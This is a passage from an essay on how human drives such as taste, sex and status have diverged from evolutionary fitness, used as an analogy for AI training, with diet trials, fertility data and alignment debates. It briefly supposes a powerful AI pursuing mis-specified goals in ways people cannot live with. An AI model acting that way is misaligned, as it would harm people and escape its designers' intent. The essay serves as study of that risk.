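| None, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| A little for eating, much more for doing what it had not done recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, and did far worse than one that wandered at random. The reward for novelty kept the bird visiting all the corridors, which made up for the fault in its model. Singh and colleagues relate this to animals that explore for its own sake. Under certain conditions, hungry rats prefer exploring unfamiliar spaces to eating, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned it as a way to get food.

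The researchers conclude that hunger and curiosity differ only in how directly they relate to reproductive success, and that even sex only predicts it. They say a simple reward for fitness would be enough if the agent lived long enough in stable surroundings and had a learning method that eventually found the best behaviour. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who similarly conclude that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by wanting as many descendants as possible. Without that understanding, according to the economists, valuing intermediate acts such as eating and sex gives an evolutionary advantage. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis apply the idea to engineering, arguing that someone designing an agent with limited abilities can do well to give it goals that differ from the designer's own.

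These experiments show that the most successful inner reward can differ from fitness. They do not show how often natural selection finds such a reward, since the researchers searched systematically through the possible functions and the worlds were tiny. The researchers also did not move the winning agents to a world where the old cues had stopped working. However, the agents kept opening empty boxes during the foodless first half of the box experiment, which gives some idea of what would have happened.

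*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes simulations by Aaron Walsman, Joseph Bejjani and their colleagues at the Kempner Institute, in which agents had no reward. A small neural network controlled each agent, and its offspring inherited the network with random mutations. Where food was far from water, agents with better senses, such as an internal compass, reliably evolved long journeys between the two. In small worlds, useful behaviours sometimes appeared and then vanished by chance. The results fit the claim that selection depends on the signals available to an organism. The researchers varied the agents' senses and the size of the world but not what the signals meant, so the simulations are not evidence about divergence.

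*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers what a drive for fitness would have to aim at. It describes a hypothetical population of identical agents that all face the same choice between two actions. The first action is correct in 80 per cent of generations, and the second is correct in the rest. Agents that choose correctly leave a fixed number of copies, and the others leave none. Each agent would maximize its own chance of success by always taking the first action, but if they all did so, the population would die out the first time the second action was correct.

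The population grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of its members take the first action and 20 per cent take the second. An individual that follows this mixture succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so a desire to maximize its own expected number of offspring would have been the wrong drive. The result depends on all members sharing the same luck and on the unsuccessful ones leaving no copies.

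### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a population of foragers lives on three wild foods.

| Food | Sweetness | Calories per meal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 1 | 20 |
| Roots | 3 | 80 |
| Ripe fruit | 8 | 140 |

At each meal, a forager finds two of the three foods, with every pair equally likely, and eats one of them. It leaves one surviving child for every 40 calories in its average meal, and its children inherit its genes. Foragers with one variant of a gene are indifferent to sweetness and choose at random, so they average 80 calories a meal and leave two children. Foragers with another variant always choose the sweeter food, so they average 120 calories and leave three.

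If one forager in a hundred starts out liking sweetness and the rest are indifferent to it, the odds that a forager likes it rise by half each generation. About 37 per cent like it after ten generations, and about 97 per cent after twenty.

A third variant could make its carriers detect calories directly. They would choose the same foods as the foragers who like sweetness, because the sweeter wild food always has more calories. If the extra brain tissue this required used 3 calories per meal, they would keep 117 calories and leave slightly fewer than three children. Selection would then favour the liking for sweetness only because it uses fewer calories.

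Now suppose that a jelly with a sweetness of 20 and no calories is available at every second meal, alongside the two wild foods. Foragers who like sweetness take the jelly whenever they can, so their average falls to 60 calories and they leave 1.5 children. Indifferent foragers take it a third of the time when it is available, so they average about 67 calories and leave 1.7 children. Foragers who detect calories ignore the jelly and still leave almost three children.

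Selection now works against the liking for sweetness, but slowly. If the population contains only the first two variants and 97 per cent of foragers like sweetness, that share will take 34 generations to fall below half. At 25 years per generation, that is about 850 years, while the jelly could spread within a lifetime.

A drive can misfire and still help overall. If the jelly were available at fewer than three meals in seven, foragers who liked sweetness would eat better on average than those indifferent to it, even though they would choose badly whenever they saw the jelly.

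### Why the mechanism does not settle scope

The jelly, like sucralose, breaks the link between sweetness and energy without widening what the foragers want. The mechanism therefore predicts divergence when cues change, but not scope extension. The computer experiments could not have shown scope extension, because their reward functions depended only on hunger, thirst, boxes and the agent's own recent actions.

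Selecting for a cue also does not guarantee that a goal will be local. Protecting one's infant is a goal about another person, and it can last for years. Selection may also fail to separate a narrow version of a drive from a broad one. Suppose that some people want the respect of their own band and others want the respect of everyone. If they never meet or hear of anyone outside the band, both groups will behave the same way and leave the same number of children. Selection could then favour one version only for some other reason, such as being easier to build. The two versions would lead to different behaviour only when there were strangers to impress, so evidence about which one people have must come from those conditions.

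## Taste and sex: how far two drives have parted from fitness

Writers on AI cite food and sex more than any other examples when they argue that humans have diverged from what natural selection optimized for. Both drives now operate in conditions that no early human met, so the evidence can show how far each has diverged from fitness and whether it now concerns more of the world. The measurements are better for food, because researchers can control what people eat and weigh what they leave.

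### Eating more than the body needs

Appetite helped human ancestors eat roughly what they needed and store something for lean times. Much of what people now eat is ultra-processed food, which manufacturers make from cheap extracts of other foods plus additives. Examples include most sweets, breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread.

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, tested how ultra-processed food affects appetite. Ten men and ten women lived for four weeks on a hospital ward at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), eating ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for two weeks, in random order. The researchers matched the meals on offer for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre, served about twice as much as each person needed, and told everyone to eat as much or as little as they liked. People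 ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, about a fifth more than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost the same amount on the unprocessed one.

Participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, so better taste probably doesn't explain why they ate more on the ultra-processed one. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals contained about 85 per cent more energy per gram. The extra calories came entirely from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed. People may therefore have kept eating until they had enough protein, though Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most half of the difference in calorie intake.

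Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) then tested eating speed separately. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, they gave 41 Dutch adults two diets for two weeks each. Both were about 95 per cent ultra-processed and matched for portion size, energy per gram and how much people liked them. They differed mainly in texture, which made one diet slower to eat. On that diet people ate 369 fewer calories a day, and the gap did not narrow over the two weeks. In an 11-day trial, described in *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, people who ate less because of texture likewise did not make up for it later. People also adjust poorly to secret changes in a meal's energy content.

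Fullness therefore seems to depend partly on how long food takes to eat and how much of it there is. Both were probably good guides to how much energy a meal contained when most food was bulky and needed a lot of chewing. With soft, dense food, people can take in a lot of energy before these cues make them feel full.

The largest effect so far comes from a follow-up study at the NIH. The study enrolled 66 people, according to the registry record in BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*. Its four diets vary in energy per gram and in their share of "hyper-palatable" foods, which combine ingredients such as fat, sugar and salt in ways that make them especially appealing. Nestle (2024), a nutrition scholar, reported early results that Hall (2024) had presented at a meeting in London. The results showed a difference of about 1,000 calories a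 day between an ultra-processed diet and a minimally processed one.

Ultra-processed food has had milder effects in longer trials outside hospital. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, supplied 55 overweight adults in England with two eight-week diets that both followed the UK's official advice on healthy eating. The participants had previously been getting about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. They lost 2.06 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. Their control over cravings also improved more on the minimally processed diet, although they rated its flavour lower. Ultra-processed food thus doesn't always make people gain weight, and its effect depends a good deal on what it contains.

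Critics find faults in nearly all of this research. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* counts nine published trials and lists problems such as short duration, high dropout and poor control of how good the food tasted. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* notes that a Japanese trial, in which people ate 813.5 more calories a day on ultra-processed food, had only nine participants, all men, and compared diets with different amounts and kinds of fibre. According to *Exposure to processing from ultraprocessed diets and in feeding studies*, differences in energy per gram could explain the results of all three controlled feeding trials it examines.

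These objections bear more on whether industrial processing is harmful in itself than on whether appetite has diverged from fitness. Even if people overeat because modern food has more energy per gram, their appetite is still responding to cues that no longer match what the body receives.

Appetite also still partly serves fitness when food resembles what our ancestors ate. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses which parts of each meal people chose in the 2019 trial. On the unprocessed diet, people ate 57 per cent more food by weight at meals but took in fewer calories. More than half of that weight came from foods with less than one calorie per gram, mostly fruit and vegetables. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people were giving up calories to get more vitamins and minerals, as some animals do when they lack a particular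 nutrient.

None of these trials measured how many children people had, and the longest diets lasted eight weeks. They show that appetite no longer matches energy needs, which is only indirect evidence about fitness. Obesity raises the risk of disease and early death, but much of that illness comes after people have had their children, so overeating may have reduced the number of descendants less than its effect on health suggests.

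### Signals in the mouth and the gut

People go on enjoying sweeteners after learning that they contain almost no energy, but taste isn't the only signal that guides eating. Mice that cannot taste sweetness still learn to prefer sugar water to plain water, because sensors in the gut detect the sugar and signal the brain. A sweetener tastes sweet without triggering this gut signal. The pleasantness of a food can also change during a meal. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* describes how it varies with monotony and the eater's needs.

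Appetite drugs act on the signals for fullness. Semaglutide, for example, imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. People who take it feel full on less food and usually lose weight, although the drug supplies no energy. A creature whose goal was to obtain enough energy would not stop eating because of such a drug. Fullness, like sweetness, is a cue that people can now have without what it used to indicate.

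The drug pushes people in the opposite direction from ultra-processed food, and they often take it for their health or appearance. Divergence can therefore go in either direction, because people can use technology, such as a sweetener, either to get more of what a drive rewards or to weaken a drive that conflicts with something else they want.

### Ice cream and bear fat

Yudkowsky uses food to support the claim that nobody can predict what a trained mind will want. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in an earlier tweet, he imagines aliens who have studied human evolution. They know that human taste evolved to favour fat and sugar, which supply energy, and they may also work out that people would like salt. He thinks they would expect people to want bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, and would not think of ice cream.

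One blogger tried the dish. He bought a jar of rendered bear fat from a company in Vermont, added honey and salt flakes, and served it with bread and crackers at a writers' gathering. He gave it six or seven out of ten. Six of the roughly ten people who came scored both the bear fat and ice cream out of ten. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat, and one gave both full marks. Both averaged 8.5.

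The blogger knew this was weak evidence, because his tasters had all volunteered to eat bear fat, had never tried the dish before, and were comparing it with ice cream from memory. Yudkowsky replied that the dish was not a popular treat in supermarkets, and guessed that some of his readers were keen to prove him wrong. Others pointed out that bears are much harder to farm than cows, so bear fat's absence from shops may have little to do with its taste.

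The aliens in the story correctly predicted that people would like a certain kind of food. They failed to predict which food of that kind people would produce in bulk, which depends on facts about the world as well as human taste. One commenter thought the aliens could have worked out much of it. Cattle are easier to domesticate than bears, and cream, in which the fat is already mixed with water, is easier to digest in large amounts than pure fat. People are also wary of unfamiliar meat because it may carry parasites. Others replied that such explanations come easily to someone who already knows about ice cream. A fairer test would be to predict some feature of the evolved world before looking it up.

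Some human eating habits would have been easier to predict than others. Brunstrom and colleagues cite experiments in which people found foods with an even mix of fat and carbohydrate more rewarding than foods with the same calories mostly from one or the other. Other researchers have found a similar preference in other mammals, so an observer who had never met a human might well predict a liking for ice cream, or for bear fat with honey. It would have been harder to predict that people would eat hundreds of extra calories a day of food they liked no better, as they did in the 2019 trial.

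How detailed a prediction needs to be depends on what someone needs to know. The blogger himself thought Yudkowsky's argument kept some of its force, because what matters about a powerful AI is what it will do. A general forecast of the kinds of things it will like could be accurate and still not cover whether it will pursue them in a way people can live with.

### Desire without conception

Contraception is the standard example of the sexual drive diverging from fitness, since people still want sex when they know they cannot conceive. Couples who use contraceptives have usually decided not to have a child at that time, and most of them do not want sex any less as a result.

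In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky dates the break between human drives and fitness to a recent burst of technology. Two writers answer that it is much older. Jacob Cannell notes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that something like condoms existed at least 5,000 years ago. Sotala goes further, arguing in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that people have always controlled the size of their families, sometimes by killing newborns or letting them die. He cites examples from a book on the anthropology of childhood: the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births that two researchers recorded ended in infanticide.

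Sotala concludes that a desire for sex could never have been enough, since a baby dies unless someone wants to look after it. Selection also gave people a desire to have children and to care for them. He cites a 2022 poll in which all but 22 per cent of people had children or wanted them. On this account, contraception has disconnected sexual desire from having children, but the other drives still work.

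He also thinks that the number of children people want has always depended on their circumstances. Foragers, who must carry their young from camp to camp, tend to want few children. Farmers, whose children can work, want more. Hanson has suggested that growing wealth is making people live and think more like foragers. If he is right, small modern families could come from the same evolved response to circumstances.

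The comparison is imperfect, however, because killing a newborn could leave a forager with more surviving children. If she cannot carry two small children, she may lose both by trying to keep both. Foraging peoples also had to replace themselves over the long run or die out. A couple in a rich country who stop at one child are not usually protecting that child's survival. The response may be old, but it now leads to families too small to replace the parents.

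A commenter on Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res, 2022) suggests a sharper test. Doctors can remove and store a woman's eggs, and other women can carry the resulting embryos. The commenter thinks many women could have 50 to 100 children this way, and a few women far more. If people wanted to spread their genes, they would have taken up this technique, and a market in pregnancies would have grown around it. A few clinics arrange surrogate births, but hardly anyone tries to have children on this scale. Another commenter objects that society would condemn a woman who tried, and might punish her children as well. That could explain much of the reluctance, but it can't easily explain why so few people wish they could do it.

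Yudkowsky's example therefore holds only in a narrower form. Sexual desire does not depend on the prospect of conception, and people readily separate sex from reproduction. This does not mean people have stopped wanting children, because that desire is a separate drive with its own history.

### How much of the world these drives concern

Neither drive has come to concern much more of the world than it did for our ancestors. A sweet tooth still concerns the food a person eats. Sexual desire has always concerned another person, and it is still a desire to be with that person now or soon. Jealousy can reach further, since people care about what a partner does when they are apart. But Sotala includes jealousy among the motives that selection favoured, so this is part of the drive's original scope.

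The range of situations in which the drives operate has changed. People respond to a sweetener as they would to sugar, to sex with a condom as they would to unprotected sex, and to a pornographic film as they would to a person in the room. Technology also lets people satisfy these drives with things made far away, such as a film from another continent, but the viewer still wants only an experience in front of their own screen.

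A drive for sweetness with a wider scope might lead someone to want sugar to exist in a thousand years, whoever ate it, or to want strangers on another continent to have cake that the person would never see or hear about. Some people do want strangers to eat well, but concern for others explains this better than a sweet tooth does. The drives for taste and sex have therefore diverged from fitness, but their scope has barely widened.

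### Success by head count

How far human drives have diverged from fitness depends on how fitness is measured. Cannell argues that human evolution has been a success by any reasonable measure. He counts copies of human genes and estimates that there are more than ten thousand times as many as one would expect for an ordinary species of great ape. He thinks critics who point to condoms are faulting a detail of the design and ignoring its overall result.

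His standard for failure is extinction. If growing intelligence commonly led species to stop breeding, he argues, we should find traces of some that did, such as the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants. He knows of none. But their absence shows little about how often clever species stop breeding, because there would also be no ruins if no other species had ever become clever enough to build cities.

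Commenters under his essay reject the measure itself, saying that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the next generation, whatever the size of that generation. One commenter imagines a gene whose carriers have slightly more children than other members of their species, while each copy slightly lowers the number of children everyone has. The gene will spread until every member carries it, even if the species then dies out. A gene with the opposite effects will disappear, although it would have made the species more numerous.

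Sotala takes a real example of the same pattern from a textbook on evolution. Suppose some bushes evolve trunks and grow tall enough to shade their neighbours. They get more light and water, and spread. Once every plant has a trunk, the trees shade one another, and each spends energy on wood that it could have spent on fruit. Selection has then produced plants that leave fewer offspring on average than the bushes did.

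Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and between species, and that changing the exact definition would not make humans a failure. He is right that no plausible measure makes an abundant species a failure so far. But the argument from evolution is about what individual people aim for, which population size doesn't show. A population can grow because fewer children die, even as each person tries to have fewer. Measures of abundance also give odd results for other animals. Another commenter proposes body mass as the measure of success, but by that measure cattle are more successful than humans, only because people breed them for food.

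### Success as continued existence

Katja Grace reaches a similar verdict by a broader measure. She grants that people do not have fifty children each, as they might if they cared most about spreading their genes. But she thinks natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist and keep existing, including ideas and tools as well as genes. Humans, or important parts of what they are, may last a very long time and might even settle other galaxies. She finds this surprisingly close to what selection favours, given that people got there with urges suited to life in 200,000 BC.

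Her definition would count almost any lasting outcome as alignment with selection, even rocks persisting at the bottom of a mountain. It also leaves out relative success, the feature of selection that biologists care about most. As one critic says, selection will favour individuals who drive their own group to extinction, so long as they increase their share of what remains.

Another reply is that survival is useful for nearly any goal, so it's no surprise that humans pursue it. The human case would be encouraging if developers only wanted an AI that was good at surviving, but they want one that treats people well, which most goals don't require.

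Part of the disagreement has no right answer. If people one day replaced their DNA with some other material and flourished, the history of selection would not determine whether this counted as success or total failure, because it contains only organisms with DNA or something very like it. A reward function in machine learning can likewise leave success undefined in cases that training never included.

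### Births per woman

Wealthy societies have low birth rates. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself without migration. In its 2024 estimates, the United Nations put world fertility at about 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of countries were below 2.1, and nearly a fifth were below 1.4, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain. At 1.4, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before it.

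The same estimates put the world's population at 8.2 billion, with a projected peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Both verdicts can therefore be true, since the population is larger than ever and still growing, while people in much of the world have too few children to replace themselves. The growth comes partly from countries with higher fertility and partly from the large number of people now of childbearing age.

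Births per woman are a better measure of fitness than head count, since they reflect what people do with the opportunities they have, but they are still a rough guide. Fitness depends on how many descendants survive and have children of their own, so a parent with two healthy children may do better than one with six hungry ones. One commenter under Soares's essay makes this point about parents who delay having children to find a better partner or earn more money. Another replies that modern life is so safe that children need much less help to survive than most parents give, so parents who aimed only at fitness would have more children and give each one less.

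### A target that moves

Sotala doubts that there was ever one target for people to depart from. In his view, selection favours whatever traits help at the time, and these keep changing. Pale peppered moths were common in England until factory soot darkened the surfaces they rested on. Birds then caught more of the pale moths, and dark ones took over. When the air became cleaner, pale moths returned. Some bacteria produce a poison along with its antidote, which helps them while their rivals have no defence. When only resistant bacteria remain, selection favours those that save energy by not making the poison, and later those that stop making the antidote too. The poison then becomes useful again.

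Sotala claims that fitness only measures the strength of selection, and illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths and lets all the pale ones breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. Each copy of the gene variant for paleness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, against 32.5 for the variant for darkness. The pale variant has the higher fitness, but it would be strange to say the breeder is aiming for fitness rather than for pale moths. Sotala thinks natural selection works the same way, which is why he compares an AI trained to recognise pictures or care about people with a human selected to care about children.

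A commenter objects that a breeder chooses a colour and then arranges which moths survive, whereas in the wild the environment determines which moths survive, and the favoured colour follows from that. The colour changes with the surroundings, but the favoured moths are always the ones that survive and reproduce better. The commenter compares this with AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly by playing against versions of itself. A tactic that beats weak opponents stops working against stronger ones, but the goal is still to win. Sotala answers that AlphaGo's rewards shaped it directly towards winning, whereas selection gave humans a mixture of motives, only some of which concern children.

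The objection shows that selection favored fitness throughout these changes, even if the useful traits kept changing. Sotala makes a stronger point when he says that human minds never received fitness as a goal, but his opponents agree. They still dispute which part of human evolution resembles training an AI. The record is fairly encouraging if the closest match is the selection of particular motives, since those motives lasted, but much worse if it is the underlying selection for fitness.

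### Soares's reply

Soares argues that people are not fitness maximizers, even though many care about having children and love the ones they have. He asks readers to imagine trading their enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a form of reasoning that was better at the same evolutionary job, such as finding safe places to live, without becoming less attractive to partners. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept, but Soares would not. He also asks whether readers would be willing to die so that their atoms could become a being devoted to spreading their genes. For a true fitness maximizer, this would be close to the best possible offer.

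He similarly argues that most parents would go on loving their children if the children exchanged their bodies for silicon ones and lived without genes. Genes and children have always come together, so in ordinary life no one has needed to ask which of the two a parent values.

These examples are good evidence about what people value, though they rest on Soares's judgment of how people would answer. One commenter, who knows people who plan their lives around having children, thinks a minority do come close to maximizing fitness. Another suggests a way to test this. Poorer families often have more children, so a parent who wanted only descendants might consider raising children with few options in life, if that would lead to more grandchildren. Most devoted parents would find this repellent, because they also want their children to be happy, perhaps more than they want to have many.

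Soares also makes a more controversial claim, that an AI which valued goodness only as much as humans value fitness would produce a bad future. He reasons that a small mismatch between two goals may matter little in ordinary conditions but grows when a powerful agent pursues one of them to an extreme. Human history can't test this properly, because no person has had the power to reshape the world around one drive. It does show that people can love their children while being indifferent to genes, so parental love does not refute him.

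### Selection on the wish for children

Some writers expect natural selection to correct the divergence. Before contraception, a strong sexual desire usually led to children, whether or not someone wanted them. Now it often does not, so genes that make people want children for their own sake should spread. The commenter on Soares's essay who knows people planning their lives around children makes this argument. A commenter on Cannell's essay expects groups with large families, such as the Amish, to make up a growing share of humanity.

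An invented example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose that a tenth of people have a strong wish for children and average 2.4 each, while the rest average 1.5. Suppose also that people marry within their own group and every child takes after its parents. The odds that a person has the strong wish then rise by a factor of 1.6 each generation. People with the strong wish would be the majority after five generations, and the average number of children would be back above 2.1 after seven. The population would shrink during those seven generations, which would last about two centuries.

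In reality, children inherit their parents' desires much less reliably, and many who grow up in large religious families leave for the wider society. One commenter suggests that groups with high birth rates differ from others mainly in culture, in which case the wish for children could fade as easily as it spread.

Some genetic evidence suggests that selection still acts on how many children people have. Geneticists who studied Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 found that gene variants associated with longer schooling became rarer, because people who carried more of them tended to have fewer children. The change was small, and the variants might affect family size in many ways, so this does not show that a stronger wish for children is spreading.

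If selection does correct the divergence, it will do so by replacing people who want few children with people who want more, without needing to change anyone's desires. This would also take many generations of roughly stable conditions, and contraception became widespread only in the last few generations.

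## Status, curiosity and care: whether these drives now reach further

Taste and sexual desire still concern things close to the person who has them. Status-seeking, curiosity and concern for others are better candidates for drives that now reach further. People seek the admiration of strangers, pay for telescopes that observe distant galaxies, and send money to countries they will never visit.

### Status and reproduction in small societies

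A person's status is their relative access, within a group, to things that people compete for, especially deference and admiration. People gain status through dominance, the ability to harm others, or through prestige, which comes from being able to benefit them. Either could have helped an ancestor reproduce. Among foragers, the best hunters tend to attract more allies, more people to share food with, and more fertile wives.

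*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies to measure this link. It counted strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence as signs of status. The overall correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the standard deviation in men's number of surviving children is 2.5, men one standard deviation above the average in status would have, on average, about half a child more than men of average status. If this small advantage lasted for hundreds of generations and the traits behind it were heritable, its cumulative effect would be large.

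The same method gave a figure of 0.80 for other primates, but on a scale that stretches strong correlations, so the ordinary correlation is about 0.66. The primate figure also measures something slightly different from the human one, because it covers only mating success, while the human data include births and the survival of children.

The size of the link depended on the measure of success and on whether men could have several wives.

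| Measure of men's reproductive success | Men may have several wives | Men have one wife |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Births | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success, such as number of wives or affairs | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Survival of children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's youth or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The correlation was about as strong among foragers (0.18) as among people who grow crops in garden plots (0.17) and farmers with ploughs (0.18). It was 0.29 among herders, but that figure rests on only 15 results and does not differ significantly from the others. The data therefore do not support the idea that status mattered little until farming made some men rich, even though many foragers share food widely and let nobody give orders. The wish for status is probably a proxy drive much older than farming, at least in men, the only sex the analysis covers.

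### Status and family size in rich countries

The link between status and number of children has weakened in rich countries, and for women it has often reversed. Kolk (2023), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, added up the income that Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 received from age 20 to 60. In every cohort, men with higher incomes had more children, largely because poor men were more often childless. Among women born in the 1940s, those with little or no income had the most children. In later cohorts, women with little or no income had the fewest, and above a certain income the number of children hardly differed.

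Part of this change comes from Swedish parental benefits, which count as income and go mostly to mothers. Counting just earnings from work, the link for women turned positive only in the most recent cohorts. In *Income and fertility*, Kolk suggests that children may be becoming a luxury not everybody can afford.

Other countries show a similar difference between the sexes. The Institute for Family Studies' *More babies for the rich* reports that American women with high personal incomes still tend to have fewer children than those with low incomes. *The reproductive ecology of industrial societies* likewise reports that income tends to lower women's fertility, although accumulated wealth more often predicts higher fertility. In Japan, *Salaries, degrees, and babies* found that in every cohort born after 1947, men with degrees were more likely than other men to have children. Women with degrees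 had fewer children than other women if they were born between 1956 and 1970, but not if they were born between 1971 and 1975.

Comparing individuals can hide an effect that competition has on everyone. In South Korea, parents spend heavily on private tutoring, partly because they care how their children compare with other people's. Not every family can move ahead of the others, but the spending makes every child more expensive. *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2024) fits an economic model of this competition to Korean data. In the model, fertility would be 28 per cent higher if parents did not make these comparisons. Richer Koreans could have more children than poorer ones even if the pursuit of status lowered the birth rate of both groups.

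Some psychologists call this an evolutionary mismatch, meaning that a drive now operates in conditions unlike those that shaped it. In *Desire for social status affects marital and reproductive attitudes*, Lim, Li and colleagues propose that a growing desire for status in industrial societies affects how people feel about marriage and having children. In *When social status gets in the way of reproduction in modern settings*, Yong, Lim and Li (2024) apply the same idea to low fertility in general.

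The pursuit of status has therefore diverged from fitness, though less completely for men than for women. One commenter on Sotala's post, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, notes that some sperm donors have hundreds of children for less effort than many men put into video games. Yet very few of the millions of men who compete for promotion try to spread their genes this way.

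### Whose admiration people want

Societies award status for very different things, from killing a giraffe to publishing a proof, but children everywhere learn what their own society admires, and many come to want it. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* cites this as a success for natural selection, which somehow gave human brains a reliable tendency to learn what high status is. The drive now guides behaviour in an immense range of settings that no ancestor met, which is one kind of scope extension, but this does not show whether people now seek admiration from others who are further away.

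Ngo and colleagues' example of a wish for worldwide approval relies on the assumption that these drives now reach further. One reason to agree is that people care whether distant admirers are real. A singer who discovered that most of her followers were computer programs would probably be upset, even if her follower count stayed the same. She wanted real people to admire her, most of them far from any group that could have helped her ancestors.

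She may also be responding to cues of approval much as the tongue responds to sucralose. For most of human history, applause came from people who could help or harm the recipient, so there was little selection pressure to be indifferent to applause from anyone else. If that is the whole explanation, her drive itself has not expanded, and she only has the means to reach more people.

Some evidence suggests that status among nearby people still matters most. In 2012 the psychologist Cameron Anderson and his colleagues found that, among students and other groups, the respect and admiration people had from those they dealt with face to face predicted their happiness better than their income or social class did. A person can rank high nationally and still be unhappy if colleagues look down on them.

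The wish for fame after death is harder to explain by contact, because the dead cannot hear applause. The wish also predates modern technology. In the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, which is about four thousand years old, the hero sets out to make a name that will outlast him. In the *Iliad*, Achilles weighs a long, obscure life against an early death with lasting glory.

The desire for renown after death may lie partly within the status drive's original scope. A dead hunter's reputation could still help his children marry well, so selection could have favoured caring about one's reputation a generation or two after death. In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith explained it differently. He thought that people who die for renown enjoy it beforehand in imagination, so distant admirers matter only because the person pictures them while alive.

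Smith's account is probably incomplete. Imagining future admiration is pleasant partly because people expect it to be real, and someone who wanted only the pleasant image would have no reason to risk their life to make it accurate. Some people seem to want the admiration itself, though it is hard to say how many.

### Drives that prescribe actions and drives that do not

Another commenter in the same discussion under Sotala's post argues that drives differ in how much of a person's behaviour they fix in advance. At one end are blinking and breathing. The commenter says we have a "breathing goal" only in the sense that a cup has the goal of holding water, because the goal is simply the behaviour. At the other end are the desire for knowledge, the desire for justice, altruism and the fear of death, which fix almost nothing about what a person does.

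Selection could shape blinking directly by favouring individuals who blinked at the right moments, but it could not shape rocket design this way because no ancestor built rockets. It could, however, favour a desire for knowledge, which led our ancestors to do things like try plants to find out which were edible. Individuals had to work out for themselves how to satisfy this desire. In new circumstances their reasoning leads to different actions, so the same desire now also leads people to read books and do abstract mathematics.

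The commenter's main example is the eradication of smallpox. For nearly all of history, nobody could have eliminated a disease, and people often explained disease as a punishment from the gods. The commenter thinks old drives, including altruism, were enough to bring about the change.

Sotala agrees that old drives can produce very different behaviour, but doubts that this amounts to a sharp left turn. He argues that if human values had changed that much, people today would not recognise ancient motives. But readers can follow the characters in Homer, and anthropologists who live in remote societies come to understand the people there. Pacific islanders made long voyages of exploration, so Sotala thinks their ancestors would have understood a story about two tribes racing to reach the Moon.

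Sotala considers a harder case, a tribal warrior who values killing and enslaving his neighbours and would despise modern office workers. He explains the warrior with a two-level model, in which people share deep values, such as love, respect and power, and learn strategies for obtaining them. These strategies shape what people find beautiful or shameful. War was how a man in that society won respect. If the warrior learned that he could win it in other ways, his disgust might fade.

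However, recognising a motive is a poor test of how far it extends. The warrior would understand a woman who risks her life for any child, but that would not tell us whether he thought a foreign child worth the risk. Sotala comes close to this point. He thinks ancient people would celebrate the end of a disease, but might wonder why anyone took the cure to all of humanity instead of keeping it for their own tribe. He mentions Prometheus, who stole fire for all humankind, as a sign that this might not puzzle them after all.

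The commenter's spectrum does not measure scope either, because a drive can leave the choice of actions completely open and still concern very little of the world. The fear of death has led people to found hospitals, but in its simplest form it concerns one person's survival. Curiosity has led people to study galaxies, but an astronomer who wants to know how fast a galaxy rotates usually doesn't want to change its speed, so her desire is mostly about what she herself knows.

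### Three explanations for a wide goal

A goal that seems wide can have three explanations. The drive itself may have come to concern more of the world, as the argument for scope extension requires. The goal may still be near, but technology may have given people more distant ways to pursue it. Or people may have learned the wider goal from others, by example or argument. Someone who keeps pursuing a goal after learning that they can never observe the result probably has more than a near goal. Comparing people who were taught the wider goal with people who were not can then show whether it came from teaching.

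| | The drive itself widened | Only the reach of means grew | Other people taught the wider goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The person can never learn the result** | Still pursues it | Stops | Still pursues it |
| **The person grew up without the teaching** | Has the wide goal anyway | Has only the near goal | Has only the near goal |

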